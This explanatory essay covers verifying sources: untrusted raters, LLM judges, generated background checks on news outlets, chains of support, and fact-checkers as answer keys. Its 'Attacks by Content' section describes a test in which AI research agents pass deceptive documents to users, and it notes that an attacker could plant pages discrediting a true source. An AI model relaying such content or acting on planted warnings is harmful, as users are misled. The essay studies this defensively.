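In practice each source covers only a few questions, and two sources may have none in common. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) covers this case for people who rate items, such as students grading one another's work. There are n raters and n items, and each item has a quality between 0 and 1. A manager wants to find the best items, which are a fraction β of the total. A fraction α of the raters is reliable, meaning that their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors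 are independent. The others may collude, and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave.

1. Each rater rates k items chosen at random.
2. An algorithm estimates which items each rater would put in the top fraction β. It fills the gaps by assuming that the full table of ratings contains only a few distinct patterns, since reliable raters share one.
3. The manager rates k₀ random items, after everyone else has finished, so that dishonest raters can't adapt to the manager's choices.
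4. The algorithm keeps the αn raters whose estimated lists fit the manager's ratings best, and combines their lists.

With 99% probability, the average quality of the selected items is within ε of the best possible, provided that

- k ≥ C × 1 ÷ (βα³ε⁴)
- k₀ ≥ C′ × log(1 ÷ (αβε)) ÷ (βε²)

C and C′ are constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. Neither formula contains n, so the manager's work doesn't grow with the number of items. If half of the items are good (β = 0.5), the formulas give these numbers before constants and logarithms:

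| Reliable raters (α) | Error allowed (ε) | Checks by the manager | Ratings by each rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10% | 200 | 160,000 |
| 1/4 | 10% | 200 | 1,280,000 |
| 1/4 | 20% | 50 | 80,000 |
| 1/10 | 10% | 200 | 20,000,000 |

Two hundred checks are feasible (the logarithm would raise this to about 880 in the second row), but nobody is going to rate 1.28 million items, and the requirement can't be met with fewer items than that. So builders can't follow the theorem in practice, but it does establish that the manager's checking need not be the bottleneck, because the untrusted raters have to do most of the work.

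That demand may come mostly from the method of proof. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the manager's share is close to the minimum when α is no larger than β, but they think the raters' share is probably higher than necessary. They hope for a bound of about log(1/α) ÷ (min(α, β) × ε²), which would mean roughly 550 ratings per rater in the second row.

Reliable raters may be harsher or more lenient than the manager, as long as they rank items in roughly the same order. But if items are either good or bad and reliable raters match the manager only 60% of the time, the guaranteed error triples. Bringing it back down takes nine times as many checks by the manager (1,800 instead of 200) and 81 times as many ratings from each rater.

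A builder can also save work by choosing what to check. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2023) train a program to classify items using labels from workers who may be mostly dishonest. Suppose 20% of the workers are honest and err at most 1% of the time. The dishonest workers and the honest ones who err make up at most 80.2% of the workforce, so any answer with more support than that must be right. When support is lower, a trusted expert can label the item and the program can drop the workers who got it wrong, so dishonest workers have to answer correctly or risk removal. The number of expert labels stays constant regardless of the job's size, but the proof requires honest workers to err less than α/16 of the time, where α is the share of workers who are honest. In this example, that limit is 1.25%.

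### Very small honest minorities

Honest evaluators can be much rarer if there are enough evaluators in total. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) has each evaluator answer r randomly chosen yes-or-no questions out of n. If r is 2, each evaluator gives one of four possible pairs of answers. If more than a quarter of the evaluators are honest and never err, the true pair always gets more than a quarter of the responses. All four pairs can't get more than a quarter, so the builder can rule out at least one pair of answers for every two questions without ever ruling out the truth. Only a limited number of substantially different answer sheets remain, and a fixed number of random checks is enough to choose among them.

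In general, the method works if the honest fraction of evaluators, α, exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − 2p)^r, where p is the error rate of honest evaluators and r is the number of questions each evaluator answers. With ten questions each, α has to exceed only 1/1024 if honest evaluators never err, 1/613 if they err 5% of the time, and 1/110 if they err 20% of the time. No method can do better. If each evaluator answers two questions, and exactly a quarter of the evaluators are honest and never err, the dishonest ones can divide themselves equally among the three false pairs of answers. Each of the four possible pairs then gets a quarter of the responses, and the data don't show which pair is true.

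The guarantee holds only if the number of evaluators exceeds roughly n^r, where n is the number of questions and r is the number of possible answers to each. For 100 questions with ten answers each, that is 10²⁰ evaluators, more than ten billion times the number of people alive. Meister and Valiant also promise correct answers only to all but a small share of the questions, because getting every one right can require checking almost all of them.

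Their method can pick out any group, not only the truthful one. One of their examples is a market survey that didn't record which customers were students. A company could hire some students to rate a few random products and then recover student opinion on all the products from the old survey. Similarly, if a partisan supplies the "verified" answers to political questions, the method will recover the partisan's version of everything else.

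### More accurate lists

The best answer on one of Charikar and colleagues' lists may still be inaccurate. For an average with α at one quarter, their bound on its error is about 2.9 times the spread of the honest data, ignoring constant factors. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) shows that a longer list can contain a much better answer. A list of about exp(log²(1/α) ÷ ε²) entries, up to a constant in the exponent, is enough to include an answer within ε standard deviations of the true average, and no method can do this with substantially fewer.

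With α at one quarter, the list has about 2,200 entries for ε = 0.5 and an 84-digit number of entries for ε = 0.1. The number of trusted data points needed to choose from the list depends on the logarithm of its length, so it grows far more slowly, from about 31 to about 19,000. A builder could instead ignore the untrusted data and average about d ÷ ε² trusted points to estimate d quantities at once. At ε = 0.1, using the untrusted data therefore reduces the number of trusted points needed only if d is above roughly 190, again ignoring constant factors.

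Chen and colleagues assume that the honest data follow a bell curve whose spread is known exactly. If the builder knows only an upper limit on the spread, the number of verified points must grow with the number of quantities. Charikar and colleagues prove that with α at one quarter, getting the error on 100 equally variable quantities below about 0.2 standard deviations takes at least 49 verified points. Real claims rarely come with a known bell curve, so the less favourable case is the safer assumption.

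### When a language model rates everything

A language model can produce a million ratings at little cost, but people still have to review some of the items. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) treats human ratings as correct. A model rates all N items, people rate a random sample, and the differences between the two in that sample then correct the model's average. The number of human reviews this saves depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. Matching the precision of n\* human reviews still takes at least n\* × (1 − R²) of them, however many ratings the model adds. With R² at 0.7 and 2,000 model ratings, 65 human reviews give the same precision as 200 without the model, and more model ratings cannot reduce the number of human reviews needed below 60.

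An R² of 0.7 may be optimistic for a builder who is testing the best available program. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can't cut the number of human labels by more than half, which corresponds to an R² of 0.5 in Kim's formula. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

Kim's calculation also has a narrower purpose than the clustering methods. Sixty-five reviews might be enough to establish that a fact-checker is right about 80% of the time, but the resident still wouldn't know whether its verdict on the water is correct.

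### From raters to news sites

These results carry over to news sites only if the builder draws the verified claims at random. If the builder always checks claims that fact-checking organisations have already covered, a site can be careful about those and careless about everything else. Under Kim's method, the random draw can include health claims more often than sports results, as long as the builder sets the probabilities in advance and weights the results accordingly. Checking only disputed claims, as Zeng and Shen do, is a good way to expose bad sources but gives a distorted estimate of a source's overall accuracy.

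The claims also have to be checkable. A laboratory can measure lead in water, but an outsider usually can't find out what an unnamed official told a reporter. A site that reports measurements accurately but invents anonymous quotations would pass every check the builder can make. The mathematics can't fix this, because checkable claims are evidence about other claims only if the source is equally honest about both.

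Reliability may not carry over between topics either. Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources rates the Huffington Post as fairly reliable on non-political topics. But *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) describes a program, trained on how editors treat sources, that gave it only a 7% probability of being reliable on COVID-19. The score reflects editors' behaviour rather than a count of errors, but it suggests that people who work with sources every day don't trust a source on every subject just because they trust it on one.

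News sites also choose their topics, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues assign items to raters at random. *Differences between Health Related News Articles from Reliable and Unreliable Media* (2018) found that unreliable outlets gave noticeable space to nutrition, weight loss and hair care. When both kinds of outlet covered cancer, the reliable ones wrote about research studies and the unreliable ones about vaccines and autism. A builder may therefore find few claims to compare them on. Honest outlets that reprint the same agency story also share its mistakes, which breaks the assumption that reliable raters err independently.

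One remedy is to draw a separate sample for each topic. For four groups and a 1% risk per topic, the table above gives 9 checks per topic if the wrong groups are right half the time. Twenty topics would then take 180 checks, or about 18 weeks of work for one person at four hours per check. If the wrong groups are right 90% of the time, the twenty topics would take 1,100 checks and more than two years.

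## Looking up a source's record, and deciding how many layers to check

A builder can look up what other people have found out about a source instead of spending weeks or years checking its claims by hand. A journalist who has never heard of a news site will search for its owner and for any corrections it has printed. A program can do the same search in minutes and write up the results as a media background check. But the search results come from sources too, so the builder has to decide whether to check those as well, and where to stop.

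### How a program writes a background check

Schlichtkrull's method combines what a language model learned in training with what a search engine finds:

1. Give the model the source's name and ask for a short list of everything it knows about the source, such as who funds it, what biases it has and which fact-checks it has failed.
2. Search the web for the name together with a fixed set of terms: "ownership", "funding", "about", "political leaning", "fact-check" and "retracted article". Keep the top 30 results for each search. (The paper mentions seven searches but lists these six.)
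3. Turn each search into a question, such as "Who owns this source?", and have a second, smaller model extract an answer from each document.
4. Return the list to the first model along with the extracted answers, and ask it to add anything new without deleting what is there. Repeat until the answers run out.

Fixed searches worked better in early trials than letting the model write its own, but they also pick up whatever people discuss most online. One test question was whether Syria had complied with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the two sources were the Syrian state news agency and the Guardian. The program's check on the agency usefully listed the government as its owner and funder. Two of the six points in its check on the Guardian covered the newspaper's ownership and its owner's apology for the founders' links to slavery, which has no bearing on chemical weapons.

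None of the four steps tests whether the documents are reliable. The answer to "Who funds this source?" can come from either a court record or a competitor's blog post. Because the model can only add to its list, a false statement added early tends to stay.

### How much the checks find

Schlichtkrull compared the program's background checks against 6,709 by volunteers at Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that reviews news outlets. The main measure is fact recall, the share of facts in the volunteers' check that the program's check also supports. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 22.7% from memory and 26.1% with search, and contradicted about 6% of the facts in both cases.

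The scoring exaggerates the failure somewhat. Even when Schlichtkrull compared the volunteers' checks with themselves, the automatic scorer recognised only 84.1% of the facts. The experiment also removed Media Bias/Fact Check and any website linking to it from the search results, so that the program couldn't copy the answers, whereas a program in ordinary use could read those pages. But the program did omit facts that a reader would most want to know. In ten checks that Schlichtkrull read by hand, the omissions included three failed fact-checks, three political leanings and two sources of funding.

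In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) repeated the exercise for 200 outlets with eight models, including the same version of GPT-3.5. They saved 21,921 web pages in advance so every model worked from the same evidence and nobody had to pay for searches. GPT-4o mini had the best recall, but it was still only 29.85%. Retrieval helped seven of the eight models, but never by more than about three percentage points.

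Stronger models have come out since and may well do better, but no model can find what nobody has written, which matters most for small outlets. Nichols and colleagues rated a sample of 108 checks from 0 to 3 for how much they revealed about a source's credibility. Among the local outlets, 71% scored 1 or less. The check on *The Jackson Sun*, a local newspaper, mentioned that there was no public record of its failing a fact-check. The same is true of any paper that fact-checkers have never examined, so the missing record is a good sign only if they have examined this one. The news site that reported lead in the town's water is probably in the same position.

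The revision step also caused problems. In seven of its 27 checks, a Mistral model replaced its opening points, which gave the basic facts about the outlet, with a note that they were unchanged. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote that a Boston television station had no notable failed fact-checks, then added that someone had cited the station as an example of distorting facts. It kept both statements, as its instructions required.

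GPT-5 mini was the only model that often added caveats about its evidence. One check included the caveat that a page listing Democratic candidates and their endorsers did not prove that the outlet itself had endorsed anyone. Such caveats can catch some errors without another search. But they made the checks much longer, with a median of 458 words against 194 for GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5 mini's checks still got the lowest ratings for informativeness.

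### Whether the checks improve decisions

An incomplete check may still be better than none. Schlichtkrull had eleven researchers in language technology answer questions from pairs of sources that disagreed, sometimes with generated checks on both sources and sometimes without. They rated the difficulty of deciding which source to trust at 1.95 with the checks and 2.88 without, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). With the checks, they also found the questions easier to answer and more often felt that they had enough information, but these differences were not statistically significant. Some participants who got no check looked the sources up themselves.

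In a second experiment, GPT-4 answered questions from a single document, with or without a check on the document's source. The researchers preferred the answer with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the answer without it in 26. Both experiments measured what people felt and preferred. A check that confidently named the wrong owner could also make people feel that deciding whom to trust was easier.

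Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, measured correctness. They collected 611 claims that fact-checkers had already settled and for which Google returned documents on both sides. Three language models then judged the claims, using background information from Media Bias/Fact Check in one of three ways. The program could discard documents from sources with a poor record, rank passages by credibility as well as relevance, or show the model a description of the source beside each passage. When the models answered directly, their accuracy was:

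| Model | No background | Discarding documents | Ranking by credibility | Description beside each passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 71.4% | 71.5% | 67.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 78.4% | 78.4% | 75.6% | 79.2% |
| Mistral | 77.6% | 77.7% | 75.1% | 79.9% |

Descriptions helped a little, but ranking by credibility made results worse. Ge and colleagues explain that the most credible source often isn't the one with the relevant passage. In the water case, a national newspaper that mentions the town in passing could push the local site's measurement off the list. A score also omits detail, such as whether a site is unreliable on politics but reliable on public health.

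The gains are modest. Since 486 of the 611 claims were false, a program that rejected every claim would be right 79.5% of the time, and only one figure in the table is higher. On a measure that gives true and false claims equal weight, Mistral improved from 70.8 to 73.1 with the descriptions. Asking Llama to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 77.6% with no background information, though the same request made the other two models less accurate.

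Media Bias/Fact Check doesn't cover every source, so Ge and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with generated checks, which brought no clear improvement. They then gave 20 of the claims to four researchers, who got 49.45% right without background information, 50.34% with the volunteers' checks and 48.47% with generated checks added. Ge and colleagues conclude that the generated checks misled people, which seems too strong. Each person judged only ten claims, so changing one of the forty answers would shift the score by 2.5 percentage points, more than any of these differences.

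### Warnings that are always right

A much larger effect appears in a test of AI agents, which search the web and act on a user's behalf. For *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) drafted 60 scenarios with a language model and edited them by hand. In each, an agent doing research finds a deceptive document, such as an appeal from a fake charity, and decides whether to include it in a summary for the user. The documents contain no hidden commands, so security tools that look for such commands would miss them.

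On average, the agents passed along 88.6% of the documents. Schlichtkrull then gave them a sentence refuting the document, a critical background check on its source, or both. Averaged over the 19 models in the paper's results, the share they passed along fell to about 39% with the refutation, 15% with the background check and 5% with both. Larger models weren't reliably better at this. With neither, the smallest Llama model passed along 78% of the documents and the largest 95%.

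Schlichtkrull wrote the warnings knowing that the documents were deceptive, so the test simulates a verifier that is always right. A real verifier would miss some deceptive documents. If it gave a correct warning for half of the documents and nothing for the rest, the agents would pass on about 52% of them. The scenarios also included no honest documents, so an agent that discarded everything with a warning attached would have had a perfect score. Outside the test, an attacker could exploit that habit. The water company could pay for a page that calls the news site unreliable, and the agent would then discard a true report about lead.

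### What a second layer costs

To guard against false warnings, the program could check the sources behind each background check in the same way, but the number of documents rises very quickly with each layer. Seven searches with 30 results each return up to 210 documents. If each comes from a different source, checking all those sources means reading 210 × 210 = 44,100 documents, and the next layer adds more than nine million. At one second per document, the first layer would take three and a half minutes, the second about 12 hours and the third 107 days. Running only the six searches that the paper lists would reduce the third layer to 5.8 million documents, or about 68 days.

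The program can avoid a lot of repeated work by storing each finished check and reusing it. The amount of work then depends on how many sources there are, not on how many layers the program explores. Media Bias/Fact Check covers almost 7,000 outlets, and checking each of them once would use at most about 1.5 million documents.

Storing checks saves work only because chains keep returning to sources the program has already seen. On a finite web, any long enough chain must do this. If there are N pages and the program keeps moving from a page to one that supports it, then after N steps it has made N + 1 visits, so it must have visited at least one page twice. A chain without repeats must end sooner, either at a page with no supporting page or when the budget runs out. A finite web therefore rules out the endless, non-repeating chain that Agrippa's trilemma allowed for.

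### Pages that support one another

A chain can return to its starting point without anybody planning it. Nichols and colleagues mention that background checks link to their evidence, which can include other background checks. Suppose that a program writes a check on the news site from pages that repeat its Media Bias/Fact Check rating, and that someone publishes the result. The next program to search for the site's reputation finds the original rating, the pages that repeat it and the first program's check. These look like several sources, but they all depend on one volunteer's opinion. If the volunteer then consults the published checks when updating the rating, the rating becomes evidence for itself. This bootstrapping is hard to see because it is spread over many pages.

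A single owner can create a smaller circle of sources. The Media Bias/Fact Check entry on Rebel News, a conservative website, notes that the site often cites its own pages. The owner of Natural News, which publishes conspiracy theories, has other sites, including News Target and Trump.news. A reader who found the same story on all three might mistake it for independent sources agreeing.

Knowing who owns what would expose many of these circles, but generated checks are weak on ownership. Finding out what else an owner controls takes a second search. Schlichtkrull found that 40% of a sample of the volunteers' checks contained facts that need this second step. The ten generated checks that Schlichtkrull read by hand left out five such facts, and the automatic scores didn't reflect the omissions.

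### Why the far end of a long chain may not matter

The best reply to all this is to reject the regress argument's premise that an endless chain of support can't support anything. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) argue in *Fading Foundations* that such a chain can give a claim a definite probability, provided that each link makes the next one more likely without guaranteeing it.

Suppose that the water has a 0.9 probability of containing too much lead if the news site is reliable on the subject, and a 0.2 probability if it isn't. Suppose that the site's reliability depends in the same way on whether the ratings site grades well, and so on down the chain. If the next item in the chain has probability p, the probability of the claim is

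- 0.9 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7 × p

Each link multiplies the influence of everything behind it by 0.7. After ten links, the item at the far end has a weight of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so it hardly matters whether that item is true:

| Links between the claim and the far end | Probability of the claim if the far end is false | Probability of the claim if the far end is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
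| 2 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

In an endless chain, the probability settles at the solution of x = 0.2 + 0.7x, which is 2/3, or about 0.67. In general, if an item has probability α when its support holds and β when its support fails, the probability settles at β ÷ (1 − α + β).

C. I. Lewis argued from 1929 that this is impossible, and Bertrand Russell published the same argument in 1948. They multiplied the probabilities along the chain, so ten links of 0.9 give 0.35 and an endless chain gives zero. They concluded that any probability must rest on something certain. But the multiplication omits the chance that a claim is true even though its support fails, as when an unreliable news site is right about the water. Hans Reichenbach pointed out the mistake to Russell, who admitted it within a month. Lewis still disagreed,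 and in 1952 he challenged Reichenbach to prove that such a chain could give a probability other than zero. Reichenbach died the next year without publishing an example, but Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply one.

Other critics object that calculating the probability a chain settles on isn't the same as having reasons for a claim, since nobody can go through infinitely many reasons. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that nobody has to, because every extra link narrows the range of possible answers, as the table shows. A person can decide how much precision they need and stop when they reach it. With these numbers, ten links are enough to fix the probability to within three percentage points.

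The influence of the earliest link fades faster when each link depends less on the one before it. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.02 if she didn't. The probability in this chain also settles at 2/3, but each link passes on 97% of the influence from further back. After ten generations the earliest ancestor still has a weight of 0.74, and it takes 116 generations for that weight to fall below 0.03.

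If every page in a chain copies the one before, the original page's influence never fades, however long the chain is. Each page is true if the previous one is true and false if it is false, so α is 1, β is 0, and the claim is exactly as probable as the original. Atkinson and Peijnenburg exclude such chains, along with those whose links approach perfect copying too quickly. This is a large exception on the web, where so many sites repeat other people's stories.

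Circular support is mathematically much like an endless chain. If each of two pages has a 0.9 probability of being true when the other is true and 0.2 when it is false, each has an overall probability of 2/3, as in the chain. If the pages copy each other, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, and every probability from 0 to 1 fits equally well. If two AI-written pages took the lead figure from each other, a resident would learn nothing about the water from their agreement.

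Even when the links are loose, somebody has to supply the 0.9 and the 0.2. Changing the 0.2 to 0.05 makes the endless chain settle at 0.33, and changing it to 0.4 makes it settle at 0.80. The far end of the chain no longer matters, so the result depends entirely on these two numbers. Atkinson and Peijnenburg raise the problem themselves, with a fairy tale in which the power to turn a prince into a frog is inherited like the trait in the bacteria. The calculation works equally well for the fairy tale. They answer that the probabilities for real bacteria come from observation and experiment, though they don't claim this would satisfy someone who doubts all observation. They also consider the case where the conditional probabilities need support of their own, which turns the chain into a network. The influence of distant foundations fades there too, but the calculation still needs further conditional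 probabilities to start from.

For a fact-checking program, the builder would get these observations by counting. They would check some claims from sites that a ratings site had graded, and compare how often the highly graded and poorly graded sites were right. To do this, the builder must already have trusted answers about whether those claims are true. So Atkinson and Peijnenburg's result means that the builder doesn't need a trusted page at the end of every chain, but they still need some trusted answers to measure the links.

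### When to stop

The simplest rule is to check a fixed number of layers, and all the experiments above in effect stopped after one. A fixed number makes the amount of work predictable, but a question about drinking water then gets only as many checks as one about a film star's age. The rule is also easy to exploit. If a program always checks two layers, the owner of a false news site can set up a ratings page that praises the site and a third page that recommends the ratings page.

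Another rule is to stop when the chain reaches the user's trust base. For a resident who trusts the library, the program can stop at the library's page. But many chains will never reach anything the user trusts, especially for a small local site. To save time, the program can start from the trusted sources instead. If the resident trusts ten sources, it can search those ten for any mention of the news site or the ratings site, which takes far less work than reading 44,100 documents. If it finds no connection, it should report that none of the resident's trusted sources vouches for the site.

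A program can also stop when another layer is unlikely to change what the user does. Suppose the resident will switch to bottled water if the chance of too much lead is above 50%. With the probabilities used above and no specific information about the chain, the estimate is 0.67, so the resident switches. The middle column of the table shows how far bad news could lower that estimate:

| What the program might find | New estimate | Does the resident still switch? |
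|---|---|---|
| The news site is unreliable | 0.20 | No |
| The ratings site grades badly | 0.34 | No |
| The library's recommendation is worthless | 0.44 | No |
| The librarian knows nothing about ratings sites | 0.51 | Yes |

The first three searches could change the decision, so they may be worth paying for. The program doesn't need to look up the librarian.

For some decisions, this search isn't worthwhile. If the resident would pay for a laboratory test at any risk above 5%, the program can recommend the test immediately, because even the worst finding about the site leaves the estimate at 0.20. A newspaper that wants to be 95% sure before it accuses the water company also needs the test, because a favorable finding about the site can't raise the estimate above 0.90.

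The probabilities here are invented, and a real program would need measured ones. The calculation also assumes that the librarian affects the claim only through the pages in between. If the program found that one company ran the news site, the ratings site and the page recommending it, every link would change at once, so shared ownership is worth searching for even when nothing else about a distant page could matter.

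The rule should also account for how likely each finding is. For a small local outlet, the first background check will probably find almost nothing. It could change the resident's mind, but a laboratory test is much more likely to, and it measures the water itself rather than someone's reputation.

A sensible program would use all three rules. It would stop at the trust base or when no likely finding could change the decision, whichever came first, and use a fixed depth only to limit the amount of checking. It should also report which rule ended the search, since "this chain ends at your library" and "the search reached its depth limit" give the resident very different reasons to believe the report about lead.

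## Testing the verifier when the answer key also needs trust

Once a program can look up sources and decide when to stop, its builder has to find out whether it judges those sources well. The usual test compares the program's ratings with an answer key. But a good score means little unless whoever made the key can also be trusted.

Research on automated source checking often uses Media Bias/Fact Check as the answer key. Schlichtkrull scored generated background checks by how well they matched the ones on that site, as did Nichols and colleagues, and Ge and colleagues call the site's ratings "ground truth".

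### How Media Bias/Fact Check rates an outlet

According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, a reviewer reads at least ten headlines and five full stories, then scores the outlet from 0 (best) to 10 (worst) on four counts. The factual rating is a weighted average:

- score = 0.40 × failed fact-checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

Each uncorrected failure in the past five years adds a point to the first count, up to ten. A total of 0 is rated "very high", anything else below 2 is "high", 2.0 to 4.4 is "mostly factual", and 4.5 to 6.4 is "mixed".

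Only the first count mainly measures mistakes. On the weights alone, an outlet with ten failed fact-checks and perfect marks for everything else scores 4.0, or "mostly factual". A site with no known errors that cites nothing and names no owner or author scores 5.0, or "mixed". Reviewers can also lower a rating for serious faults, so actual ratings may differ. Readers may well want a rating that covers how an outlet behaves as well as how often it is right, but such a rating is an awkward answer key for a program meant to predict which sites publish true claims.

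The site's separate credibility label measures accuracy less directly. An outlet gets up to four points for factual reporting, three for lack of bias, two for traffic and one for being at least ten years old. A new local outlet with a "high" factual rating, a slight political lean and few readers gets 3 + 2 = 5 points, which is "medium". If the same outlet had a large readership and were ten years old, it would get 8, which is "high". A program tested against this label can therefore score higher by favoring large, old outlets.

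Media Bias/Fact Check, which supplies the answer key, rarely checks facts itself and relies mainly on members of the International Fact-Checking Network, such as PolitiFact and Snopes. Its reviewers judge the rest, and one editor has the final say. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a team of three volunteers and no paid employees. The site doesn't claim that its ratings are perfectly objective.

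Critics often accuse Media Bias/Fact Check of political bias. In July 2026, its *About This Data* page listed 1,231 right-leaning outlets with low credibility and 527 left-leaning ones. The site attributes the gap to people submitting more right-wing outlets and to political networks that have set up more than a thousand websites imitating local news. The same page lists 2,153 strongly right-leaning outlets and 939 strongly left-leaning ones, nearly the same ratio, which is consistent with that explanation. But Media Bias/Fact Check assigned both the leanings and the credibility labels, so its figures can't show whether it is harsher on one side. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their system inherits any systematic bias in the ratings.

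### What a match with the key shows

Suppose a key correctly labels 90% of sites as reliable or unreliable. A program that matches the key on every site repeats all of its mistakes, so it is also 90% accurate. A program that matches the key on 90% of sites could be anywhere from 80% accurate, if it differs only where the key is right, to 100% accurate, if it differs only where the key is wrong. The program with the lower score may therefore be the better one, and we couldn't tell from the scores alone.

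The same difficulty affects tests of people. Ge and colleagues asked annotators to rate the sources of conflicting documents. Of the 619 ratings of mainstream news sources, 58% were "reliable" or "very reliable", 37% were "neutral" and 4% were "unreliable". The paper concludes that the annotators trusted these sources too much, because Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged about 30% of them. That conclusion assumes that Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings are right. It also counts every "neutral" rating as trust, which makes the annotators look more trusting.

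Even agreement with the key can be hard to measure. In Schlichtkrull's experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote some of the background checks and also did the marking. It extracted facts from the volunteers' texts and judged whether the generated checks supported them. Schlichtkrull examined ten cases by hand and agreed with 93.9% of the model's judgements. But the model extracted only 59.8% of the facts in the volunteers' texts, so the score left out much of the key. The key also has gaps. Of the 40 sources in Schlichtkrull's experiments with human participants, Media Bias/Fact Check covered 29, and nine of those entries were incomplete or lacked crucial information.

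### Whether ratings of news sites agree

A builder might trust the key more if other raters reached the same results independently. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings that together covered 11,520 websites. The sets came from Media Bias/Fact Check, the companies NewsGuard and Ad Fontes Media, eight professional fact-checkers who rated 60 sites, and two compiled lists. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Lin and colleagues call this substantial agreement.

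Some of it comes from shared sources. One of the compiled lists, the Iffy Index, includes only sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates low, as its creator told the journalism institute RJI. The other merges lists from several media and fact-checking organisations. The Iffy Index is also a crude rating as Lin and colleagues used it, because they gave full marks to every site that wasn't on it. The website What Does It Mean therefore got the top score, although the eight fact-checkers had given it the lowest.

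Raters whose scores correlate highly can also differ greatly in severity. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the fact-checkers scored 80% of their sites below 0.6, while Ad Fontes Media scored 29% of its sites below that level. Much of this gap probably arises because they rated different sites, but they can differ widely on the same site too. Media Bias/Fact Check gave the news site Common Dreams 0.75, Ad Fontes Media gave it 0.60 and the fact-checkers gave it 0.03.

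Lin and colleagues then used a statistical model to fill in missing ratings and combined the ratings into one score, which captures 68% of the variation. This figure adds little evidence that the raters agree, because the team generated several versions of the missing ratings and kept the one with the highest average correlation between raters. Some of the 16 columns they combined were also averages or minimums of other columns. The combined score should still be useful because it dilutes the quirks of any one rater, but as Lin and colleagues point out, it keeps any bias that all the raters share.

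Raters also vouch for one another. PIEGraph's *Methods and Data*, from a university project that scores news sources, notes that NewsGuard gives Media Bias/Fact Check 100 out of 100. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* merges existing lists, and one of its conditions for including a list is that other reputable sources use it. A list can therefore qualify partly because it is widely used, and each project that adopts it adds to that use.

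### Whether fact-checkers agree about claims

Since Media Bias/Fact Check depends on fact-checkers, a builder also needs to know whether fact-checkers agree. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that only about one statement in ten had been examined by both. They mostly agreed on outright truths and falsehoods but agreed less on statements in between.

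An earlier version of the paper, which Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) quotes, gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures how far two raters get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

- κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two checkers would agree on 30% of statements by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means they agree on about 66%. Lim considered this much too low by social science standards.

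A larger comparison looks far better at first. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, used software to match 749 of Snopes's 11,639 articles with PolitiFact articles on the same claim. The ratings were identical in 521 cases, or 69.6%. The team read the other 228 pairs and found only one real contradiction:

| Reason the ratings differed | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "Miscaptioned" | 98 |
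| The checkers emphasised different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes wrote "Unproven" where PolitiFact wrote "False" | 13 |
| The ratings contradicted each other | 1 |

One contradiction in 749 pairs overstates how well the ratings agree. The team reread only the pairs whose ratings differed and found that the software had wrongly matched 57 of them. It probably mismatched some of the agreeing pairs too. Leaving out the 57 raises the share of identical ratings to 75%, but leaving out any mismatched pairs that agreed would lower it again. The 59 differences in emphasis also matter when an answer key needs one label for each claim.

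The two organisations also don't always work independently. One claim was that the rapper DMX took a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack. Snopes rated it "Unproven", and three days later PolitiFact rated it "False" and cited the Snopes article. The verdicts differed here, but a builder should count agreement between checkers who read each other's work as less than two independent votes.

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's database of 30,573 false or misleading statements by Donald Trump as president. The Post had covered 77.4% of the 513 statements that PolitiFact rated half true or worse. That is far more overlap than Lim found, probably because the Post was trying to catalogue everything. The study reports moderate agreement on how deceptive the statements were, and almost complete agreement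 on whether they were deceptive at all. The main comparison included only statements in which both organisations had already found some fault, which makes the second result less impressive.

The cleanest design gives every checker the same list. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers each researched the same 207 articles. Small, politically balanced groups of laypeople, who rated only the headline and opening, matched the professionals' average about as well as the professionals matched one another. That is encouraging for a builder who needs a cheap second answer key. It also suggests that agreement among professionals is a fairly low standard, since people who read only two or three lines can meet it.

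### Language models as raters

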